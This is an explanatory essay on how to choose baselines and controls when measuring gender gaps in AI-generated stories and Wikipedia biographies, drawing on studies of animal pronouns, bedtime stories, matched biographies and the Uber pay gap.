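Equal shares of men and women are a poor baseline for factual questions. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) scores accuracy and fairness separately, and high fairness scores are not expected on questions about facts. A single score would mislead. The image generator Midjourney, for example, scored 64.4 on facts about gender, not very far above guessing, but did well on fairness, apparently because it produced much the same mix of people whatever the question was.

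Equal shares also depend on the list of categories. With two genders, an even split nearly matches the US population. But if non-binary people are a third category, equal shares would require a third of all characters to be non-binary. Zheng and colleagues object that equal categories give each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one. Splitting a group into two categories also raises its total share, even though the people in it are the same.

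Researchers measured how much the choice of baseline matters for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. They had six models create 51,840 characters across 12 places and six roles, then scored each set of characters from 0, for matching the baseline, to 1, for having nothing in common with it. When they scored the same characters against equal shares for each category instead of population shares, the scores moved by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model.

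### Shares in the real world

For a text meant to inform, the obvious baseline is the real-world shares of men and women in the group it describes. A guide to nursing careers that showed mostly male nurses would give students a false idea of the profession.

A text can match one part of the real world and not another. Bommasani and Liang checked their scores on jobs with strong gender stereotypes and found that Wikipedia's passages about librarians leaned male, although the US stereotype of a librarian is a woman. Most of the librarians Wikipedia discusses held senior posts, such as Librarian of Congress, and historically men held most of those posts. Wikipedia's librarians may therefore match senior librarians reasonably well but librarians in general poorly.

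A second problem is that the real world may be unfair. Zheng and colleagues argue that the makeup of an occupation results from education, hiring, promotion and sometimes discrimination, and that accurate statistics don't show which of these causes a story ought to reflect. A fictional executive can be convincing without belonging to the group that usually holds the job. Zheng and colleagues would accept workforce shares for a simulation of a workforce or a historical reconstruction, but not as the default for fiction.

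For a request that names only a job and a country, Zheng and colleagues prefer the country's population as the target, with every resident counting equally. They reason that the country determines which public the characters represent, and that treating some of its members as unsuitable for a role needs a justification. This gives the same target for every job, so invented nurses and invented soldiers alike would be half men and half women. Some people will welcome that and others will find it absurd. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the target rests on a premise people can reject, and that a distance from it doesn't by itself show unfairness.

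This baseline doesn't include any correction for past exclusion. Someone might defend a model that makes 80% of its executives women by arguing that older fiction had so few. Zheng and colleagues don't rule out such a correction, but they would want the person to say which groups it covers, how large it should be, and why.

### The text it came from

The natural baseline for a translation, summary or retelling is the original, and for a language model it's the training text. Comparing a text with its baseline helps locate the source of a gap. If 69% of the characters in the training text are male and 69% of the characters in the model's stories are too, the model has copied the gap without widening it.

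Models can widen the gender gaps in their training text. In the extreme case, a model that always picked the likelier gender would turn a 69% majority into 100%. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that models tend to concentrate on the dominant patterns in their training text and drop the rarer ones, so their output would be narrower than reality even if the training text recorded it perfectly.

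That isn't inevitable. Bommasani and Liang compared the training text of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 250,000 samples of its writing. The samples were slightly less gender-biased than the training text, even though the model's internal representations of words were more biased. GPT-2 never had the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, and Rios-Sialer cites evidence that such training reduces variety. That might explain the difference, but results from one old model aren't enough to establish it.

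The main weakness of this baseline is that it counts any gap already in the source as unbiased. A model trained only on novels without women could write more novels without women and score a perfect 0. The baseline is also often impossible to use, because many developers keep their training text secret.

### What people write

Another option is to give people the same task as the model. If they produce the same gap, the model is at least no worse than they are.

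Finkley and colleagues could do this because one of them had worked on a survey for The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data-journalism project about the gender of animals in children's books. The survey asked 1,327 people to continue a story, in up to three sentences, that began with an animal saying it must go to the river. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit. To avoid making people think about gender, the instructions mentioned only a study from the 1980s with surprising results.

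Finkley and colleagues gave the six models nearly the same task, without the remark about the 1980s. They used the same seven animals but added a farm, a kitchen and a store to the destinations. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The models wrote 50 stories for each combination, 23,800 in total. The researchers used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal.

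People's answers aren't a neutral standard, since a critic may object to the habits they reflect. It also matters who answers. These respondents were readers of The Pudding who accepted an invitation, and of those who gave their gender, more were women (578) than men (413). The respondents still wrote roughly three masculine animals for every feminine one.

Published books give a different human baseline. The Pudding's team read about 300 popular picture books and recorded how each referred to its animal characters. Of the roughly 800 animals in the chart, 66.1% were "he", 31.3% were "she" and 2.6% were something else, usually "it". The ratio of "he" to "she" is about two to one, compared with three to one in the survey. The Pudding suggests that authors choose their characters deliberately and may be trying to avoid stereotypes, while the survey was meant to capture what people do without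 much thought.

### One model under several baselines

OLMo3, a small open model, was the most neutral of the six models, avoiding "he" and "she" in 85.3% of its stories. The table compares it with people, the six models combined, and GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study.

| | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun | Gap in points | Masculine per feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
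| People (river only) | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 26.4 | 3.0 |
| Six models, all settings | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 38.4 | about 19 |
| Six models, river only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% | 28.8 | about 11 |
| OLMo3, all settings | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.1, all settings | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 63.4 | about 36 |

OLMo3 falls short of an even split by 8.3 percentage points, the smallest gap of the six models and less than a third of the gap in people's stories. Someone who cared mainly about this figure would call OLMo3 a clear improvement on human writers.

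OLMo3 appears about as lopsided as people are, with 3.6 masculine animals for every feminine one, compared with 3.0 for people. With this many stories, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. But the true ratio may be somewhat higher. When Finkley and colleagues checked a sample by hand, a fifth of the stories the software had labeled feminine weren't. If that holds for OLMo3, its ratio is closer to 4.5.

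OLMo3 does far worse than people on the share of animals that are female. A parent who read one of its stories every night for a month would expect to come across one female animal, compared with four in stories by the survey's respondents.

These verdicts conflict because neutral stories shrink the gap in percentage points without changing the ratio. If a model replaced nine in ten of its "he" stories and of its "she" stories with "it" stories, the gap in points and the number of "she" stories would both fall by 90%, but the ratio would stay the same.

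Bommasani and Liang's score shows the same conflict. If we look only at animals with a gender, OLMo3 scores 0.07 and GPT-5.1 scores 0.45, so OLMo3 is much closer to people. If we count neutral stories as a third category, OLMo3 scores 0.77 and GPT-5.1 scores 0.51, so GPT-5.1 is closer. Both calculations use the same stories and human baseline.

I would give the most weight to the share of feminine animals if the question is whether children will encounter any, and to the ratio if the question is which gender a model uses more often when it assigns one.

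The comparison with people is only rough for OLMo3, because its figures cover all four destinations and the survey covered only the river. Across all settings, the six models together wrote masculine animals slightly more often than people did (40.6% against 39.8%), but in the river stories alone they did so less often (31.6%). They wrote feminine animals about one-sixth as often as people did across all settings, and about one-fifth as often in the river stories. All six models were in use in 2025 and their developers have since released newer ones, so these percentages may not describe current models.

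### Does neutral wording erase women?

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral wording to prevent gender bias. If so, it seems to have failed in these stories, because masculine animals are still common and feminine ones have almost vanished. They argue that readers need to see both their own group and others represented, and that models should spread genders more evenly across characters instead of avoiding gender.

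But there is a good case for neutral wording. The prompt doesn't give the animal a gender, so a model that writes "it" hasn't added one. "It" is also ordinary English for an animal, and nearly half of the people in the survey used a neutral pronoun or none. Finkley and colleagues welcome gender-neutral language in general, particularly where it recognizes non-binary people, but they don't think it does so in these stories, since only two of the 23,800 used "they" for a single animal.

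Across the six models, the share of masculine animals fell steadily as neutral wording increased. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 used neutral wording least but still wrote feminine animals in under 2% of stories, while OLMo3 used it most and had the second-highest share of feminine animals. The comparison therefore doesn't suggest that neutral wording mainly displaces feminine characters.

The results for individual animals support Finkley and colleagues better, because the models used neutral wording most for the animals most likely to be called "she" and kept calling dogs "he". In the river stories, the models were neutral about birds 98.7% of the time and about cats 88.6% of the time, while people were neutral 64.2% and 52.7% of the time. Birds and cats were the two animals that leaned most feminine in the survey. For dogs, the models were *less* neutral than people, at 35.9% against 43.3%.

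Still, neutral wording probably explains only part of the shortage of feminine animals. GPT-5.1 made 7% of its cats feminine and 14.7% masculine, and used neutral wording for the rest. If it had given every cat a gender in the same proportions, about a third would have been feminine, but its overall share of feminine animals would have risen only from 1.8% to about 5%. Giving every bird a gender might have raised the share further, but too few birds had a gender to tell.

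Finkley and colleagues' proposed remedy also needs a baseline. They want a more equal distribution that includes masculine, feminine, non-binary and trans characters as well as some ambiguity, but they don't say in what proportions. Zheng and colleagues' objection to equal categories applies here, because the proportions would depend on how many categories there are.

### The people in a text and the people who use it

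All of these baselines are about characters. Another standard is whether a system works equally well for everyone who uses it, which Cabello and colleagues call empirical fairness. They distinguish this from association bias, where a model represents words for different groups in systematically different ways. They argue that fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other.

They show this with an imaginary population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners. Each group complains about one of the others, and southerners use "northern" as a negative word. Software that judges whether a message is positive or negative learns from these messages that "northern" is negative. That looks like bias against northerners, so a developer makes the word neutral. The change doesn't help northerners who use the software, because they never use the word, and it makes the software miss some of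 the southerners' complaints.

The developer's change would help northerners as users only if they used the word "northern" more often than other people, or differently. Cabello and colleagues think this is rarely true of words for groups, apart from reclaimed slurs. They cite research in which the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a Chinese social media user was a young woman.

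Cabello and colleagues also tested 13 language models. They measured association bias by how strongly each model linked "he" and "she" with 60 jobs. They measured fairness by comparing how often each model's guess for a missing word in a sentence matched women's answers and men's answers. They found no consistent relationship between association bias and fairness. RoBERTa-base was among the most biased models on one measure of association, yet it had nearly the smallest difference between how often its guesses matched women's answers and men's answers.

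This is fairly weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general. Only thirteen models were tested, all small by current standards, and the measures of association often disagreed with one another, which would hide any relationship. The imaginary population is more convincing because it shows how the two can diverge even without measurement error.

A publisher that gives female and male characters equal numbers of adventures would still have to ask children to find out whether girls and boys enjoy the books equally.

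### Changing only the gender

The last baseline needs no outside statistics. A researcher makes a request twice, changing only the gender, and uses each result as the baseline for the other. With texts that already exist, the researcher can't rerun the request, so the nearest substitute is to compare people who match in other respects.

Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, write a love story about a nurse. The model wrote more same-sex relationships when the story's opening marked the nurse as male than when it marked the nurse as female. When the opening gave no gender, the model usually made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man. Sometimes it did so even after an opening that mentioned the nurse "and his partner". Comparing only the male and female versions would miss this default, so it's worth running a third version that leaves the gender out.

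Muthukumarana and colleagues applied the method to bedtime stories by changing the gender of the child who would hear the story. They start from the principle that when nothing is known about a child's interests, changing the child's gender shouldn't "systematically restrict the capabilities, activities, or roles" in the stories on offer.

They prompted 16 models to write stories of 100 to 200 words. Each prompt specified one of 12 storytellers, from mothers to family doctors, one of 35 countries as the family's origin, and whether the child was a girl or a boy. They requested five stories from each model for each prompt, 67,200 in total, and kept 62,873 after removing refusals and failures. They then counted words from published lists, such as words for agency (roughly, ambition and control) and communion (warmth and connection).

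| Words per 1,000 | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

With the models pooled, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words than stories for daughters, for every storyteller and every country. But the differences were small. A 150-word story had about 5.2 agency words for a son and about 4.8 for a daughter. Both kinds of word appeared in more than 98% of stories for either child.

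Career words were more than twice as common in stories for sons, but there were only about 320 in the whole collection, so most children of either gender would hear none. This makes the gap harder to interpret as a restriction on daughters.

Word counts are also an imperfect guide to what happens in a story. Three people read 50 pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair had more agency and which had more communion. They agreed with each other fairly well, but their judgments of agency correlated only weakly with the word counts (0.25, where 1 is a perfect match), and the true correlation could be zero. For communion, the correlation was 0.67. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore treat their results mainly as differences in vocabulary, not as proof of a restriction.

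The 8.5% difference would probably count as bias by itself under the fairy-tale study's normative assumption. Under the bedtime-story principle, it's a reason to read the stories and check whether those for daughters have fewer explorers and inventors. If a parent mentions that a daughter loves horses and a son loves trains, the principle also allows their stories to reflect that, even though the measured gap would be large.

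In other cases the principle is stricter. Suppose that stories for sons and daughters contained equal numbers of agency words, but "bravely" described crossing oceans in the sons' stories and tidying rooms in the daughters'. A count of agency words would find no gap, but the daughters' stories would offer a narrower range of activities. Sons could also object under this principle if their stories left out friendship and care.

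The principle of treating sons and daughters identically applies only when a request mentions the listener's gender, so it can't settle whether the fairy tales have too few female characters, or whether more of the talking animals should be "she". A model that gave every child a story about a boy would satisfy the principle. A parent who objected to that would need a different baseline, probably an even split between male and female characters.

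## Looking for other causes of the gap

To find out whether a woman's gender affected her Wikipedia biography, a researcher can compare it with the biography of a man whose life was otherwise similar. It is hard to decide how similar he needs to be. If he has little in common with her, the comparison may only pick up differences between their careers. But if he must also have had the same job, rank and amount of press coverage, the comparison may leave out most of the disadvantage she faced as a woman.

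### Why men's pages mention football

Sports terms rank high among the words that distinguish men's Wikipedia biographies from women's. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which "footballer", "baseball" and "league" ranked highest. In the paper's own collection, the words most associated with men's biographies were "he", "his", "season", "him", "League" and "club", while those most associated with women's were "her", "she", "women", "actress" and "husband".

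They don't regard the football words as a sign of bias. Male football players outnumber female ones, both in the world and on Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's editors don't leave out women's football careers.

*First Women, Second Sex* (Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer, 2015) identified the subject's gender in 893,380 English biographies from 2014, of which 15.5% were about women. Its figures imply that athletes made up about 23% of the men's biographies and 12% of the women's. A word that appeared only on athletes' pages would therefore be almost twice as common on men's pages, even if editors treated male and female athletes identically.

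Graells-Garrido and colleagues also compared men's and women's infoboxes, the panels of key facts beside many articles. Some differences had ordinary explanations. A year of death appeared for 45% of men and 25% of women, mainly because the women on Wikipedia were born more recently and more of them were still alive. A team appeared for 14% of men and 2% of women, which the researchers attributed to the number of men in sport.

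Men were seven times as likely to have a team listed but only about twice as likely to be athletes, so the higher share of athletes among men can't fully explain the gap in teams. Perhaps more of the women played individual sports such as tennis, or editors filled in the women's infoboxes less thoroughly. The label "athlete" is too broad to distinguish these explanations, so a researcher would need to compare men and women within the same sport.

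The gap in the spouse entry is harder to attribute to other causes. Infoboxes listed a spouse for 6.9% of women and 1.6% of men, a ratio of 4.4. Even if no athlete's infobox listed a spouse, non-athlete women would still be about 3.9 times as likely as non-athlete men to have one listed. Athletes therefore can't account for much of the difference, though some other occupation might account for more.

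### Finding a comparison page

Field and colleagues wanted to match people much more closely than by a broad category like "athlete". They collected English articles about living people in March 2020 and dropped those that were very short or that editors had marked as stubs (unfinished articles), which left 444,045. For each woman's page, they used five steps to look for the most similar man's page.

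1. **Collect the category labels.** Editors tag each article with categories. The one on Steve Jobs has "Pixar people" and "Directors of Apple Inc.", among others. The collection had 209,613 usable categories, and an average page had 9.3.

2. **Give rare categories more weight.** Two people who are both "American short story writers" have more in common than two who are both "Living people", so a shared rare category counts for more.

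3. **Adjust for the number of categories, and pick the best match.** A man with 30 categories will share more of them with almost anyone than a man with 10, just because his page is more thoroughly tagged. Dividing by the number of categories overcorrects and favors pages with few. The researchers used a compromise, dividing by

$$(1 - s) \times 9.3 + s \times n$$

where *n* is the number of categories on the page and *s* is a setting between 0 and 1. They chose 0.3 after trying different values on sample pages. The divisor is then 9.5 for a page with 10 categories and 15.5 for one with 30, so the second page pays a penalty, but a much smaller one than the threefold penalty of plain division. The same man could serve as the match for up to ten women.

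4. **Discard weak matches.** If the best available man shared fewer than two categories with the woman, the researchers dropped the pair.

5. **Check the balance.** For each category, they compared how common it was in the two matched groups, using the standardized mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{difference between the two groups' averages}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

If 10% of the women's pages and 4% of the men's have the category "American film actors", the standardized mean difference (SMD) is about 0.24. If matching raises the men's share to 9%, the SMD falls to about 0.03. There is no agreed limit, but researchers often treat an SMD above 0.1 or 0.25 as a sign that the groups are still too different.

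A method can balance the categories well and still distort comparisons of length, which is one of the things it was supposed to measure. The researchers couldn't test for this on women and men, because a difference in length could come from either a flaw in the matching or the bias they were looking for. So they ran the method on groups where they expected no bias, such as 500 pages from a single narrow category. One such category might be American football players from Pennsylvania, whose pages should be much like those of players from New Jersey. If the method matched them with much longer pages, the method would be at fault. The researchers repeated the test 100 times with different categories, and their compromise in step 3 did best overall among the six matching methods they tried.

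After matching, sports terms were no longer at the top of the list. The most male words were now "he", "his", "him", "himself", "wife" and "Men". Sports terms further down were more specific and appeared on both sides, with "NBA" leaning male and "WTA", the women's tennis association, leaning female.

Finding "husband" among the most female words is weak evidence by itself that editors define women by their marriages, because few married men have husbands. Before matching, "husband" was on the female list and the male list had no word for a spouse. After matching, "husband" is still on the female list, and "wife" is on the male one. This doesn't show that editors mention spouses equally often on both kinds of page, since the lists rank words by how lopsided they are.

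### Shorter pages in fewer languages

The matching produced 64,828 pairs. (They compare cisgender women with cisgender men. The researchers analyzed transgender and non-binary people separately.)

| Average per article | Women | Matched men |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 669 | 792 |
| Language editions with an article | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Number of edits | 126 | 147 |
| Age of the article in months | 111 | 129 |

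The women's articles were about 16% shorter than the men's. They were also significantly less likely to exist in each of 63 languages, and more likely to exist in each of 18 others.

Field and colleagues suggest that editors could narrow the gap by giving articles about women more attention, since those articles have fewer edits. But those articles are also a year and a half newer. Dividing edits by age gives about 1.14 edits a month for both groups. This ratio of averages is only rough, but it suggests that editors weren't neglecting articles about women once they existed, though they may have been slower to start them.

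A longer article isn't always better, because editors often cut bloated articles, and a short one may have had more care. The 127 articles about non-binary people were, if anything, longer than those about their matches, but "Personal Life" sections made up 8.5% of their length, compared with 2.7% for the matched men. Those sections often focused on the person's gender identity. Field and colleagues consider this a possible case of "othering", in which writers mark someone out as not fitting a norm.

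### How a control can reverse a gap

Earlier studies of Wikipedia had mostly found that articles about women were longer than articles about men. In the 2014 data, Graells-Garrido and colleagues found an average of 6,013 characters for women and 5,955 for men. The difference is about ten words, but it was statistically significant because there were so many articles.

Both results can be correct. In the invented encyclopedia below, women's articles are 10% shorter than men's in each group but 30% longer overall.

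| | Men: share of articles | Men: words each | Women: share of articles | Women: words each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 60% | 300 | 20% | 270 |
| Everyone else | 40% | 900 | 80% | 810 |
| **All** | | **540** | | **702** |

Athletes have short articles, and most of the men are athletes, so the men's average is low. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Matching corrects for it by choosing men in the same proportions as the women, 20% athletes and 80% others. Those men average 780 words, 78 more than the women's 702. The women's original lead of 162 words combined a 240-word advantage from the mix of occupations with a 78-word disadvantage within occupations.

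Something similar happened in Field and colleagues' own data on race. Before matching, articles about Asian Americans averaged 738 words, compared with 711 for Americans whose pages had no label for a racial minority. After matching, the averages were 792 for Asian Americans and 854 for the comparison group. The first comparison suggests that editors write slightly more about Asian Americans, but the second suggests that they write less.

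For women, it's less clear that matching caused the reversal. Field and colleagues point out that they also excluded unfinished articles and people who had died, and that Wikipedia has changed, partly because earlier research prompted editors to write about women it had left out. The older data suggest that comparing people within broad occupations wasn't enough to reverse the gap. In 2014, women's articles were longer than men's among athletes and politicians, shorter among judges and other office-holders, and about the same length among scientists.

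Genre can help explain a gender gap in novels, as occupation can in biographies. Koolen and van Cranenburgh (2017), in *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For*, note that software can identify an author's gender from a text with relatively high accuracy, but that genre and target audience may explain some of that accuracy. They studied two collections of Dutch literary novels and concluded that researchers need to control for such factors. Suppose a collection is half romances and half thrillers, and that women wrote 70% of the romances and men 70% of the thrillers. Software could guess the author's gender correctly 70% of the time just by telling romances from thrillers, without having learned anything about how women and men write.

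### Who drops out of a matched comparison

Matching shrinks the sample. Field and colleagues started with 108,915 women and ended with 64,828, leaving out about 40% because no man was similar enough. Their results apply only to women with a male counterpart. If women in mostly female fields have especially thin or full articles, the study can't detect it.

The editors whose work the researchers are checking also assign the category labels used for matching. Graells-Garrido and colleagues mention a controversy over editors who had begun moving women out of the category "American Novelists" and into "American Women Novelists". Many readers would consider that clearly unequal treatment. It also leaves each woman who was moved with one fewer category in common with male novelists, so the matching is more likely to pair her with someone less suitable or to drop her. Field and colleagues acknowledge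 that their method can't detect differences in how editors assign categories, though they saw no evidence that such differences had made the matches unreliable.

Categories are a poor guide to fame, too. Two people can both be American novelists born in 1950 even if one has won every major prize and the other has published a single book. Field and colleagues cite earlier evidence that women with Wikipedia articles tend to be more notable than the men, perhaps because women have to meet a higher standard to get one. If that is also true of the pairs, the women's articles ought to be longer than the men's, and the true shortfall would be more than 16%.

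A single average for women can also mislead, because how well covered a group of women seems depends on whom they are compared with. Articles about African American women existed in about 0.5 more languages than articles about comparable American men without a minority label, but in about 1.3 fewer than articles about comparable American women.

### What a control can hide

Controlling for occupation can hide part of gender's effect, because a person's gender may well have affected her occupation. Statisticians call a factor that lies between a cause and its effect a mediator. Holding a mediator constant removes whatever part of the effect passed through it. For example, if publishers steer women toward romance, controlling for genre hides the effect of that steering.

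Narayanan, whose lecture argued for presuming discrimination, thinks that research on discrimination routinely explains gaps away. Researchers earn credit for finding a clever variable that earlier studies left out and that "explains" part of a gap. A study might conclude, for instance, that employers aren't racially biased and merely prefer certain universities, even though those employers never hire from historically Black colleges. Researchers can end up controlling for most of the things that make race matter in people's lives.

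Even a well-known study that found hiring discrimination measured only the effect of applicants' names. Economists sent employers pairs of made-up résumés that were identical except for the name, and the White-sounding names got 50% more replies than the Black-sounding ones. As Narayanan points out, the two applicants in a pair had the same kind of address, so the study couldn't detect employers who reject people from the "wrong" part of town.

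The lecture's main example is a study of more than a million Uber drivers by Cody Cook and co-authors, several of whom worked for Uber. Women earned about 7% less than men per hour of driving. The study attributed the entire gap to where people drove, how much experience they had on the platform, and how fast they drove. It found no contribution from riders canceling when they saw a woman's name, and Uber's algorithm for assigning trips does not use gender.

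Narayanan sees possible discrimination in all three factors. Women may avoid lucrative neighborhoods that aren't safe for them, gain less experience because harassment makes them quit the platform, and drive more slowly because riders would give low ratings to a woman who drove aggressively. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the textbook that Narayanan wrote with Barocas and Hardt, adds that faster drivers may have more accidents, so a system that pays them more for completing more trips could be underpaying women for safer driving.

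These readings are plausible, but neither the lecture nor the chapter has data on how often harassment makes women stop driving or whether women who drive fast get worse ratings. The readings show that the study's explanation is compatible with discrimination, but not that discrimination occurred.

One of the lecture's numbers also needs correcting. Narayanan says that women were 2.7 times as likely as men to drop off the platform, and complains that the study spent 71 pages on a 7% gap while ignoring a 170% one. The textbook chapter gives 2.7 as the gap in *participation*, which fits the study's own figures better. There could be far fewer women drivers mainly because few women sign up, and women who never drove can't have quit because riders harassed them. Women did leave more often than men, though, so it's still fair to ask why.

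The study deserves more credit than the lecture gives it. It reports that women leave sooner and drive fewer hours, and so gain less experience, which the textbook chapter calls a key finding. It considers safety, and finds that where drivers lived had more influence on where they drove. It describes the causes as "preferences and constraints", which doesn't imply that women freely chose to earn less. Many people would also want to know whether Uber's algorithm or its riders' cancellations cut women's hourly pay, and the study answers that question.

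The Uber study's summary goes too far in describing Uber as a setting "with no gender discrimination". The study tested for a few kinds of discrimination and found none, but it didn't test for another kind, harassment that makes women quit.

Narayanan also argues that such explanations are a bad guide to action, since they might suggest that women should just drive faster. The textbook chapter is more optimistic and more convincing on this point. It uses the study's three factors to suggest what Uber could do: make harassment easier to report, warn drivers who speed, and teach everyone the tricks that experienced drivers learn. Uber could do all of this without first settling whether the 7% gap is discrimination.

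The Wikipedia study has a limitation similar to the Uber study's. Field and colleagues measured a 16% gap in the length of existing articles, but before matching they had three times as many articles about men as about women. Matching compares only existing articles, so it provides no information about women who have none. They don't conclude, as the Uber study did, that the rest of the field is free of bias. They describe their method mainly as a way to find groups of articles for manual review.

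### Saying what each control is for

It would be a mistake to conclude that researchers shouldn't use controls. Without any, a list of football terms looks like evidence about how editors write. A better rule is to say, for each control, what question the result now answers and what it no longer covers. For the length of women's and men's biographies, that might look like this:

| Held constant | Question answered | No longer visible |
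|---|---|---|
| Nothing | How much does Wikipedia tell readers about the average woman and the average man it covers? | Nothing, but all the causes are mixed together |
| Occupation | Does a woman's article differ from that of a man in the same work? | Who gets into that work, and which kinds of work editors think deserve articles |
| Age of the article | Does it differ from an article that editors started at the same time? | Any delay in getting around to women |
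| Amount of press coverage | Do editors make less of the same material when it is about a woman? | Newspapers that wrote less about her in the first place |

The right comparison depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to train editors should probably control for all three factors, since editors can't change who plays professional football or what newspapers printed in 1985. A teacher who wants to know what students will find on Wikipedia should control for none of them, because students will read the articles as they are.

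It also helps to report the gap with and without each control. In the invented encyclopedia, readers need both the 162-word lead and the 78-word shortfall to see that articles about women are longer than articles about men on average but shorter within every group.

### The writer, the sources and society

A gap that remains after some controls still needs an explanation. Field and colleagues give three reasons why Wikipedia might portray women as less powerful than men. Editors may write unbalanced articles. Newspapers and other sources, which editors must rely on because Wikipedia bans original research, may have understated women's power. Or society may have kept women out of powerful positions, in which case an accurate article will reflect that.

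Comparing accounts of the same person or event can help separate these. Sun and Peng compared two accounts of the marriage that Wikipedia put under Career on the wife's page and under Personal Life on the husband's. Field and colleagues compared articles across languages, using 912 pairs in which an African American person and the matched comparison both had articles in English and Spanish. The two groups' articles didn't differ significantly in length in English, but in Spanish those about African Americans were about 20% shorter (660 words against 824). The people and their careers are the same in both languages, so differences in achievement are unlikely to explain the gap in Spanish.

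The researchers conclude that the cause must lie within Wikipedia, but this may be premature. Spanish-language newspapers might have written less about these people, leaving Spanish editors with less to use. The comparison largely rules out one of the three explanations, society's effect on people's careers, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two, editors and sources.

The same division applies to counts of the people newspapers quote, a common measure of women's presence in the news. Suppose a newspaper quotes 1,000 people in a month, and 300 are women. Reporters have to quote 600 of the 1,000 because of the office they hold, as with ministers and police chiefs. Women hold 25% of those offices, and 150 of the 600 are women. The other 400 are experts and passers-by whom reporters chose. Of these, 150 are women, although women make up half of the people who would have been suitable.

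The newspaper has 200 fewer women than an even split would give, 150 because of who holds office and 50 because of whom the reporters chose. Controlling for office leaves only the 50. That is the right figure for judging the reporters' choices, and an editor could act on it by next month. But readers still hear from more than twice as many men as women.

Even this division isn't exact. The editor decides which stories to cover, and a newspaper that ran more about schools and less about policing would have to quote different officials. Some of the 50 may also be the fault of university press offices, if they mostly suggest men when reporters call. A researcher could check this by comparing the experts the press offices suggested with those the reporters quoted.

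Women's measured share of Wikipedia biographies depends on similar choices. Women were the subject of 15.5% of the biographies in the 2014 data and about a quarter of those that Field and colleagues collected in 2020. Part of the difference may be real progress, since editors had been working to add missing women. But the 2020 figure covers only living people, and Graells-Garrido and colleagues had already found that women's share was higher among people born since 1943. An encyclopedia that covers every century will have a smaller share of women than one that covers only the present, because earlier societies gave women fewer ways to become famous and recorded less about those who did.

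That explanation has limits, because editors decide what counts as fame. Professional football players qualify for articles fairly easily, and most of them are men. If people in some mostly female occupation qualified as easily, the share of women would rise without any change in society or in how editors write about anyone. Field and colleagues consider this worth studying, but their matching takes Wikipedia's choice of subjects as given.

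Controlling for a character's role does less to clear the writer of responsibility in fiction than in biography. Suppose that the fairy tales contain more female servants than male ones, and that female and male servants clean equally often. Controlling for who is a servant might then remove the gap in cleaning. This would show that the gap comes from how storytellers assign roles, not from how they portray women and men in the same role. In a biography, the same result would move responsibility from the writer to the society that filled the jobs. But storytellers also decide who will be a servant, so they would remain responsible, at least to the extent that they were free to imagine a household unlike the ones they knew.

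## Judging harm when the numbers are unequal, and when they are equal

A storyteller who makes most of the servants women is responsible for that gap, but the gap may not have harmed anyone. Researchers often don't show how a gap causes harm. Blodgett and colleagues showed how common this is in a survey of 146 papers on bias in language software, all they could find from before May 2020. They sorted each paper by the harm given as its motive and, separately, by the harm its technique could measure or reduce.

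| Concern | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of jobs, loans and so on | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Some papers appear in more than one row, and the table omits 20 surveys and frameworks. Thirty papers discussed the risk of people losing jobs or loans, but only four included a way to measure or reduce such losses. A typical argument was that word embeddings contain stereotypes, that a company might use the embeddings to filter résumés, and that women might then lose jobs. Often the papers measured only the stereotypes, and the later steps were hypothetical.

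About a third of the papers had no apparent moral concern, and many of these were mainly about accuracy. Even papers with a clear motive often did not explain what was harmful, to whom, and why.

Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state those things explicitly, even when they seem obvious. They also wanted researchers to study the people the software affects, to learn from other fields how language helps keep some groups above others, and to treat representational harm as bad in itself, not just because it can lead to lost jobs.

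Six papers on African American English illustrate the difference between reporting a gap and explaining why it matters. Four reported only that language software worked less well on the dialect. The other two, about software that rates how offensive tweets are, explained why higher ratings for the dialect would matter. Websites might remove more of its speakers' tweets, speakers might have to change how they write, and other people might think worse of the dialect. Readers can test or dispute each of these claims.

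### Whether later research met the demand

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers from the previous ten years and found that 155 (82%) had no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Of those 155, 94 came out in the last five years, after the 2020 survey. (The paper's introduction gives 74 of 136 instead, also more than half.) This shows that many researchers ignored the advice, though there may still have been some improvement, since researchers also published far more papers in those years.

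A smaller review, *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), reported better results on definitions, with 75% of papers on cultural bias defining the term concretely. But only 45% gave clear moral reasons for their choices, and 10% distinctly identified the people the bias would affect indirectly. Every percentage is a multiple of five, so the sample may have been as small as 20 papers.

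The surveys by Blodgett and colleagues and by Ghosh and Wilson cover bias *in* software and leave out papers that use software to study other texts. Ghosh and Wilson list the fairy-tale study among their exclusions. Unlike most of the papers they included, that study stated its normative assumption.

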